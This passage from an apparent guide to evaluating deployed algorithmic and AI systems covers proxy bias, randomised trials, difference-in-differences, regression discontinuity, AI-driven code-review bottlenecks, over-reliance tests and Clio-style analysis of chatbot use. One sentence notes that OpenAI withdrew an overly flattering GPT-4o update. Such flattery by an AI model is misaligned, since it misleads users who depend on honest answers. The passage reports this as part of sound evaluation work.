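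The difference arose because the algorithm used future cost as a proxy for health need. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because access to care is unequal. A low bill can mean good health or poor access, and the algorithm treated both as good health. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. According to Government Technology, they reduced the bias by 84 percent in one example by considering more than future cost.

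New York regulators responded within days of the study's publication. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that they told Optum, the UnitedHealth Group business behind the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) says UnitedHealth defended the product. The researchers had already accepted that cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy, so good accuracy figures could not have settled the dispute.

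The rent office could have the same problem. If the vendor trained the tool on applications that officers had rejected for fraud, the tool predicts what officers suspect, which may differ from actual fraud. The office could check by thoroughly investigating a random sample of all applications. If applicants from two districts have the same scores but different rates of actual fraud, the scores are unfair to one of the districts.

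### Alerts in a Brazilian hospital

Eticas had records of both predictions and outcomes when it audited Robot Laura, which warns staff in Brazilian hospitals that a patient may be deteriorating. The system uses the patient's last five sets of vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation, to predict death in hospital as a proxy for deterioration. The developer gave the auditors 2,874 records from one hospital.

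The system is designed to predict about twice as many deaths as occur, so that it misses few. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its high-risk predictions were correct for 67.9 percent of the men but only 39.3 percent of the women. It also missed deaths among women in this age group disproportionately often, with a disparity ratio of 1.43 against the auditors' limit of 1.25. The auditors recommended adjusting the system and warning hospital staff that it underestimates younger women's risk.

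Some of the alerts counted as false alarms may have helped save patients. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside and the patient survives, the record shows a predicted death that did not happen. Evaluators can't use a deployed system's records to distinguish this patient from one who was never in danger.

### The missing comparison

To separate them, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the system. She can't observe both Y₁ and Y₀, a rent applicant's outcomes with and without the tool, but she can estimate the average difference across many applicants:

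average effect = average of Y₁ − average of Y₀

Once every application goes through the tool, the office's records contain only Y₁. It is tempting to compare flagged applicants with everyone else. Suppose that 12 percent of flagged applicants lose their homes within six months, against 5 percent of the others. The gap of 7 points looks like harm from the flags. But perhaps the tool tends to flag people with irregular incomes, and 9 percent of them would have lost their homes anyway. The gap then has two parts:

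12 − 5 = (12 − 9) + (9 − 5)

The flags caused 3 points of the 7-point gap, and the other 4 points reflect who gets flagged. The office's files contain the 12 and the 5 but not the 9. Comparing the year before the tool with the year after might not supply the 9 either, because rents, staffing or eviction law could have changed at the same time.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in other respects, so the outcomes of the group without the system estimate Y₀. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* points out that digital tools suit this method because an organisation can control who has access and when. If everyone already has access, evaluators can instead randomly choose whom to encourage or train to use the tool.

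*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. This design doesn't require knowing how the AI system reads an image.

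The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years. The counts below are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
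| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who are cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues tested whether screening with AI was non-inferior, meaning that its interval cancer rate was at most 20 percent higher than the rate without AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so screening with AI met the criterion for non-inferiority.

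The top of the range is also above 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer reports a best estimate of 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Passing the test still matters, because an earlier analysis found that the AI reduced radiologists' screen reading by 44 percent.

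The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, since a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.031). But sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises if screening finds more cancers or if there are fewer interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4 percent.

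Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from cancers that would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may spare some women harder treatment later. Other women may have had slow cancers that would never have troubled them, and for them the treatment itself is a harm. Kristina Lång, who led the research, told ecancer that studies of later screening rounds would help show the long-term benefits and risks. The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography device, and the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity.

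### How many people a trial needs

More than 100,000 women produced only 175 interval cancers, which is why the range is so wide. A low base rate makes a trial expensive as well as making alerts unreliable. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups and d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect.

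The choice of whom to randomise can matter more than the sample size. Suppose 5 percent of rent applicants would lose their homes without the tool, and being flagged raises that risk to 15 percent. The tool flags 770 of every 10,000 applications. If the office randomly assigns all applicants to the tool or to the old process, the two groups will differ by only 0.77 percentage points, because most applicants never get a flag. To detect a difference that small, the office would need about 14,000 applicants in each group.

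The city could instead score everyone and randomly hide half of the flags from its officers. Flagged applicants whose flags are visible would then differ from those whose flags are hidden by the full 10 points, and about 150 people in each group would be enough. But this comparison would miss any harm to the whole queue. If officers fall behind because of the flags, applicants with hidden flags may wait longer too. To measure that, the city would have to randomise whole offices or periods of time.

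### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a tool quite similar to the one in South America. In a large Colorado county, teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on the likelihood of removal to foster care within two years, so its proxy target is close to the one Eticas criticised. Its AUC is only 0.76, but it has the harder task of ranking children who have already been reported.

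The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned families to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden, and a family that was reported again stayed in the same group. A similar trial elsewhere had randomised teams by day, so a family with several reports could move between groups, which made the groups harder to compare.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer injury-related admissions. An index of hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams investigated about the same share of families as before, but chose different ones.

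The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The index result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had planned the index's six components but not the index itself. Several components reached significance only when the researchers limited the analysis to children referred in the first year, which they had not planned either. Even so, the evidence that the Colorado tool protects children is better than the evidence for the system with an AUC of 0.94, whose effect on children nobody appears to have measured.

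### Staggered introduction

An organisation that intends to give everyone a system can still learn from introducing it in stages. The evaluator measures outcomes before and after the change in a place that gets the system early, and over the same period in a place that doesn't have it yet. She then subtracts one change from the other, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (early place after − early place before) − (late place after − late place before)

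Suppose the rent office introduces its tool in the north of the city first. The share of grants that arrive late rises from 8 to 14 percent in the north and from 9 to 12 percent in the south. The south's increase reflects whatever else happened that year, such as a winter rush of applications. Subtracting it from the north's increase gives the tool's estimated effect, 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points.

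The estimate is right only if late payments would have risen equally in both places without the tool. If the city started in the north because the backlog there was already growing, the estimate will wrongly include late payments caused by the backlog. Choosing the order of districts at random helps, especially when there are many. The office must also have recorded payment dates before the launch. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises organisations to plan this early, because AI tools can be in use before anyone has measured the old process.

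### Either side of a cut-off

Many systems turn a score into a decision at a fixed cut-off. Rent applicants who score 79 and 81 are probably very similar, but only the applicant above the cut-off of 80 is flagged and has to wait for an officer. If the eviction rate jumps at 80, the flag is the likely cause. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, requires the scores, the cut-off and the outcomes, but not the model.

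*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the method to study Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system predicts each student's probability of finishing high school on time and labels them low, moderate or high risk. Schools then decide what help to offer, such as tutoring or counselling.

The predictions sorted students well. Among about 215,000 students, nearly 97 percent of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent at high risk. However, the predictions were too pessimistic, especially for White students. Predictions were around 0.35 for White students with an actual graduation rate of 80 percent, and around 0.6 for non-White students with the same rate. A school that worked through the list from the lowest prediction would therefore reach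 White students before non-White students who faced the same risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared 1,888 students whose predictions were very close to the cutoff between high and moderate risk. The system adds a margin, usually about 0.03, to a student's predicted probability and gives the high-risk label if the total is below 0.785. With that margin, a student with a prediction of 0.754 is labeled high risk, while one with 0.756 is labeled moderate risk. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label, compared with low risk, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

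A rise of 4.8 points would be substantial, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The data are consistent with a benefit of that size and with no benefit.

The method also leaves out most students, because fewer than 1 percent were close enough to the high-risk line to be in the comparison. A label might do more or less for a student with a prediction of 0.30 than for one near the line. If counsellors ignored the labels and used the predictions directly, the method could miss any benefit. Perdomo and colleagues ran a separate test for such wider effects, but it was also inconclusive.

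Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were not much more encouraging. After a year of a trial with 73 schools, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with a warning system, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. Another trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

Accurate predictions may bring little benefit if the organisation could have found the same people more simply. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available data and another only on information about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. They then compared the 11 percent of students each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent in the school-level model's group. Both groups had plenty of room for improvement, so the researchers argue that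 help which raised the graduation rate by 5 percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either.

Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level data offered "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can reduce class sizes for a struggling school, for example, but not for a single student. However, the argument depends on the assumption that help works equally well for anyone who isn't almost certain to graduate. The simpler model also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10 percent of the students in the test fell outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Missing these students may be an acceptable trade-off in Wisconsin, where five schools account for 10 percent of all dropouts, but the researchers caution against using the same approach in places such as New York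 City.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) makes the question more general by comparing an agency's options of improving its predictions or screening more people with the predictions it has. It uses theory and a case study of long-term unemployment to identify when better prediction helps more. It also argues that evaluators can't judge a risk predictor without knowing how well existing policies find the same people. In Wisconsin, that comparison would include the teachers who already know which students have stopped coming to class.

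Liu and colleagues distinguish between predicting a person's risk without help and predicting how much that help would change her outcome. Tutoring might raise one student's chance of graduating from 30 to 32 percent and another's from 70 to 85 percent. A school that ranks students by risk would give its only tutoring place to the first student, although the second would gain far more. The school might still choose the first student because she is worse off, but it should know that the expected gain is 2 percentage points instead of 15.

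Most models trained on past records predict what happens to people under whatever help they were getting at the time. If a school always gave extra lessons to students who changed schools mid-year, and most of them graduated, the model would learn to rate such students as low-risk. A school that relied on the model might then stop the lessons.

### When no fair comparison is possible

Sometimes the law rules out the comparison an evaluator wants. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm alone chose the investigations, because state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has a low score and no history with the agency. They had to use data on the teams' decisions to estimate how the algorithm would perform alone.

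A trial can also be legal but unethical. It is hard to justify randomly assigning people to something the organisation has good reason to think will hurt them. Once the rent office knows that flagged applicants wait six weeks, it should not add flags at random to measure the effect on evictions. Randomly removing some flags, or testing a faster review on half of the flagged applicants, is easier to defend. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* encourages evaluators to take such plans to an ethics committee while still designing the study.

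Another obstacle is that trials can be slow. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its full results in January 2026. A vendor may replace a model several times in that period. Shorter trials that measure early outcomes, such as payment delays, can keep up better, but they may miss the evictions that follow.

If a government has already introduced a system everywhere, there may be nobody left to randomise. An evaluator can instead compare people subject to the system with similar people outside it, or combine data from several other cities to estimate how evictions in the city would have changed without it. Both approaches need a lot of data, and an unrecorded difference, such as a local charity that helps tenants, can bias the results.

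When there are too few cases for these methods, an evaluator can use contribution analysis, which examines whether the tool contributed to particular outcomes. For each evicted applicant, she would check whether the tool flagged the application, how long the payment then took, when the landlord acted and whether the applicant had other debts. She would also ask the officers why they had delayed. With twenty such files, she could make a convincing case that the flags caused some honest tenants to lose their homes, but she could not tell the councillor how many.

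## Measuring effects on staff and organisations

Officers may delay a payment for reasons that have more to do with the office than with the applicant. Perhaps the tool flags more applications than they can read, or the colleague who used to handle the difficult ones has moved to another team. An organisation can investigate such changes without knowing how the tool works internally, mostly with records it already keeps.

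| Measure | What the rent office would record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Minutes an officer spends on an application | Leaves out work that has moved to someone else |
| Quality | How often a second officer, who can't see the score, reaches the same decision | Both officers can make the same mistake |
| Rework | Decisions the office reopens within three months | Nobody reopens a decision without noticing the mistake |
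| Queues | Applications waiting at each stage, and for how long | An average can hide a few very long waits |
| Overrides | How often officers pay an applicant the tool flagged | Doesn't show whether the officer or the tool was right |
| Appeals | Successful appeals per 1,000 applications | Misses people who never appeal |

The office needs the same figures from before the tool arrived, or from a team that doesn't have it yet. It also needs to look at several figures together, because a tool can improve one while others stay the same or get worse.

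### Faster drafting, same output

Suppose four officers in the office write decision letters and one senior officer checks them, each for six hours a day. A letter takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to check, so the officers write 24 a day and the senior officer checks 24. The office then also buys an AI assistant that drafts the letters, which cuts the writing time to 30 minutes.

| | Letters written a day | Letters the office can check a day | Letters sent a day |
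|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| With the assistant | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| With the assistant, if each check takes 18 minutes | 48 | 20 | 20 |
| With the assistant, and one officer moved to checking | 36 | 48 | 36 |

Timesheets would correctly show that the assistant saves half an hour per letter. But the office sends no more letters than before, and after ten working days 240 drafts are waiting for the senior officer to check them. If the drafts contain unfamiliar mistakes and take slightly longer to check, the office sends fewer letters than before. It gains only if it moves someone to checking, the stage that limits output.

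The senior officer could also stop the pile from growing by spending half as long on each letter. Her output would double, and the records of time and volume would look excellent. The office would have to measure how many mistakes she still catches to see how much worse her checking had become.

### Two studies of software developers

Programmers' work is unusually easy to study because the software they use logs every change. A developer saves a small set of changes as a "commit" and submits finished work as a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before it joins the main program. A "release" is a version packaged for people to use.

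*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's head of technology set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

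AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare developers whose AI use changed with coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46 percent. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

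Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers filled the gap, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, although people were also commenting on more pull requests than before, roughly 65 compared with 39.

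The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and fewer people were looking, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. He and colleagues also caution that the measure misses outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

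Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

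| Stage | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The release figure may be too low because it excludes contributions from the agents that work alone.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the new one, such as reviewing. If the previous stage produces A times as much and people's effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

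[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ is how easily more of that output can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. In the letter example σ is zero, since extra drafts cannot replace any checking.

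A doubling in one study and a 30 percent rise in the other can both be right because they describe different stages. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come in the middle of the process, and did not measure releases. The two studies found fairly similar increases in pull requests. There were 2.5 times as many on GitHub, and between 1.46 and 2.09 times as many at the company because of AI. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and used software for much of its reviewing, which removed part of the bottleneck. Releases also vary in size, so if each one now contains more improvements, a 30 percent rise understates the gain.

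Evidence from inside other firms also suggests that review is the bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined work records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. They did not complete significantly more tasks, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

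One possible remedy is to have AI review the code, and the company that He and colleagues studied relied heavily on this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling so many changes. The study can't show how much AI reviewers help, because teams that are already overwhelmed may be the ones that turn to them.

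Even the number of releases measures only what developers put out. Demirer and colleagues checked four large marketplaces for apps and other software and found more new products overall, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The software consultant James Shore defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent, and argues in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026) that faster delivery is only one component of it. For the rent office, the closest measure of value is probably the number of eligible tenants who get their money before the landlord acts.

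### Time saved and time people think they saved

Many organisations skip these records and ask staff how much time a tool saves them. A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows that the answers can be very wrong. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one.

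The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. At these rates, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the developers believed it would have taken about 89 minutes without it.

The developers recorded the time for each task themselves, so their error was probably in estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI. A survey question such as "How much time did the assistant save you?" requires respondents to make that same estimate. If staff log their hours instead, the evaluator can compare the time taken with and without AI.

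The trial used AI tools from the first half of 2025, and its finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second experiment that August with 57 developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results were unreliable. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

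The true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have discouraged others. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

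Organisations that want a randomised comparison should therefore run it before staff come to depend on the tool. The rent office could also avoid the problem of held-back tasks by assigning applications to officers at random as they arrive, so that nobody chooses which ones to include.

Even an accurate estimate of speed can overstate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. People use AI for tasks, such as building a dashboard, that they would not otherwise have thought worth the time. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

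### An AI assistant in a government department

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions gave 3,549 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, from October 2024 to March 2025. Its evaluation used interviews and two surveys, one with 1,716 responses from users and the other with 2,535 from staff without the tool. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, about 4 percent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and 73 percent of users said their work improved. Most users were in central office roles, so the results may not apply to staff who deal with claimants.

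The comparison group makes this evaluation more useful than a survey of users alone. Users scored 0.56 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction, but some of that gap could have already existed if keener or happier staff were more likely to get a licence. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the department did not allocate licences at random, relied on what staff reported, and had no measurements from before the trial.

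A larger survey would not solve this. Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* describes a trial across government with more than 20,000 officials, who reported saving 26 minutes a day. If people misjudge how long work would have taken without the tool, asking more of them only measures the same misjudgement more precisely. DWP could have allocated its 3,549 licences at random among the staff who wanted one, then compared those who got one with those who didn't. It could also have timed a common task, such as preparing a briefing, and had managers grade the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

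A saving of 19 minutes also doesn't show what the department gained. Staff might have used the time to clear a backlog, improve a document or go home on time. All three are benefits, but only clearing a backlog would shorten a queue. After its own Copilot trial, the Department for Business and Trade concluded that it still needed to assess value for money.

### Testing whether human oversight works

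Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels, and the EU AI Act asks deployers to describe their human oversight. An assessor can easily confirm that a reviewer exists, but to find out whether the reviewer makes any difference, she has to measure how often staff correct the tool when it is wrong.

A common substitute is the share of cases that someone reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted formal human reviews of code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use had been formally reviewed by a person. The rate for AI-written changes was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. The overall difference may therefore depend on who submits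 AI-written code. A high review rate also does not show that reviewers caught any mistakes.

Override rates have a similar weakness. The rent tool flags 770 of every 10,000 applications, of which 485 are honest and 285 fraudulent. Imagine two teams of officers that each review a set of 770 like this and pay 485 of them:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applications paid, out of 485 | 440 | 305 |
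| Fraudulent applications paid, out of 285 | 45 | 180 |
| Override rate | 63% | 63% |
| Share of wrong flags corrected | 91% | 63% |

The two teams override the tool equally often. But Team B pays honest and fraudulent applicants at the same rate, so it does no better than picking applications at random. It refuses 180 honest applicants, four times as many as Team A does.

To calculate the last row, the office has to know which flags were wrong. It also needs to know how officers would have decided without the flag. It could test both as follows:

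1. take closed applications for which a thorough investigation has established the right answer, including some that the tool did not flag;
2. give them to officers as part of their normal work, showing the flags to a random half of the officers and hiding them from the rest;
3. stop the decisions from reaching any applicant;
4. compare how often the two groups are right, separately for correct and incorrect flags.

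The office should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not which applications are part of them. Suppose that officers who can't see the flags decide 80 percent of both honest and fraudulent cases correctly. With the flags visible, they catch 92 percent of the fraud but pay only 55 percent of the honest applicants. Seeing the flags has reduced their accuracy on honest applications by 25 percentage points, which is a direct measure of over-reliance. Across the 770 flagged applications, they would make about 529 correct decisions with the flags and 616 without them, so seeing the flags makes their decisions less accurate overall.

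Experiments have found that skilled professionals can rely too much on AI. In a 2023 field experiment, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, researchers gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without AI. Current models would handle many such tasks correctly, which makes errors rarer but could also make people less alert to them.

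Developers in METR's first trial could ignore AI on any task where they expected it not to help. Being allowed to use AI still slowed them down, so they apparently misjudged when it would help and kept using it when it made them slower. The trial doesn't show that they accepted more faulty code.

The evidence from the company with the doubling target is suggestive, but it does not come from an experiment. As the load grew, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Approving without comment may be sound if the change is good. In *Level Up!*, 89 percent of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. This is reassuring, but it is another self-report. The company could test whether its developers catch errors by inserting known faults into a practice copy of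 its program.

Staff can also rely too little on a tool, like the caseworkers who largely ignored suggestions for helping jobseekers. The same test would detect this, because officers who ignore correct flags would catch no more fraud with the flags than without them.

### Skills and responsibility

Officers who always see a score may gradually lose the ability to judge applications without it, and new recruits may never acquire that ability. The office could check by having all officers decide 20 closed applications without the tool every six months. To separate lost skill from inexperience, it should compare recent recruits with earlier recruits who had served equally long when they took the same test. It therefore needs to run the first test before introducing the tool.

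People who are reluctant to work without AI may still have the skills to do so. One developer in METR's second experiment completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden, but may have been able to do them. The difference between reluctance and lost skill matters for oversight, because a reviewer who only dislikes working unaided can still catch errors. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that the ability to check AI's code is concentrated among experienced developers. If an organisation stops training beginners because AI does their tasks, it may later run short of people who can review AI's work.

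Work can also move between jobs. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers increased their output most after adopting AI, by about 86 percent, probably because it let people who had written little code contribute more. An evaluation of only the engineers would have missed this increase and whatever the managers stopped doing to make time for coding.

An assessor can examine responsibility by comparing who is supposed to do each job with who does it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a method that begins with a table of everyone involved and their responsibilities at each stage, from the decision to build a system to monitoring its use. The assessor then interviews each person about what they actually did. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating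 housing assistance, and found that it could identify problems specific to each. They did not test whether organisations with clearer responsibilities get better results.

For the rent office, the table would show who chose the cut-off of 80, who reviews the flags, who watches the backlog and who answers complaints. The assessor might learn from the interviews that the officers expect the vendor to monitor wrong flags while the vendor expects the officers to do it, much as New York's Office for the Aging relied on the vendor of its companion device. The assessor should also compare the interview answers with the system's logs. If an officer is responsible for reviewing every flag but opened only a tenth of the files, the office needs to find out who, if anyone, decided the rest.

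## Studying general-purpose chatbots

The rent office's fraud tool has one purpose, so an assessor knows that its output is a score, that the people at risk are applicants, and that the outcomes to watch are late payments and evictions. But people use general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, for many different tasks. A tenant might use the same chatbot to fill in her grant application, find out what an eviction notice means, plan dinner, and talk about how worried she is.

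Each of these uses needs a different measurement. The assessor would check whether the application succeeded, whether the legal advice was right, and how the tenant felt some weeks after the late-night talk. Nobody can list all the uses in advance, because users keep finding new ones. Canada's questionnaire includes a question about the kind of decision a system makes, but for a chatbot the answer changes from one conversation to the next. A chatbot also affects people who never use it, such as the landlord who receives the tenant's letter and the friend she would otherwise have phoned.

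Some uses are also much more common than others. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.8 percent of use, looking for information 24.4 percent and writing 23.9 percent. Only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

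An average over all uses can hide what happens in the rare ones:

average effect = sum over all uses of (share of use × effect of that use)

Suppose a chatbot raises wellbeing by 1 point in 98.1 percent of uses and lowers it by 20 points in the other 1.9 percent. The average effect is 0.98 − 0.38 = +0.6, which looks like a small benefit in every use. Real effects also have no common unit, since nobody knows how many saved minutes make up for a month of loneliness. An assessor therefore has to find out what people use the chatbot for before deciding which effects to measure.

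### Grouping conversations without reading them

The provider has the conversations, but they are full of private details and there are far too many to read. In 2024 Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that uses Claude to sort them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and summarises one feature of each, such as the task, leaving out private details. The tenant's conversation might become "help writing to a landlord about late rent".
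2. The tool turns each summary into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means groups the summaries. It picks a set of central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
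5. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further check removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. The tool arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can move from "writing" down to letters about housing.

The analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

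This method's main advantage is that it can reveal uses nobody thought to ask about. Tests before release cover only problems that someone has anticipated, which is partly why OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a kind of misuse that can be invisible in any single conversation.

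The privacy protection does not guarantee anonymity. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by outside researchers, is about extracting private information from this kind of summary. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that Anthropic was about to publish. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source program. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. That should protect users better, but it will also remove more of the rare uses, which may include some of the most serious harms.

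### What usage logs leave out

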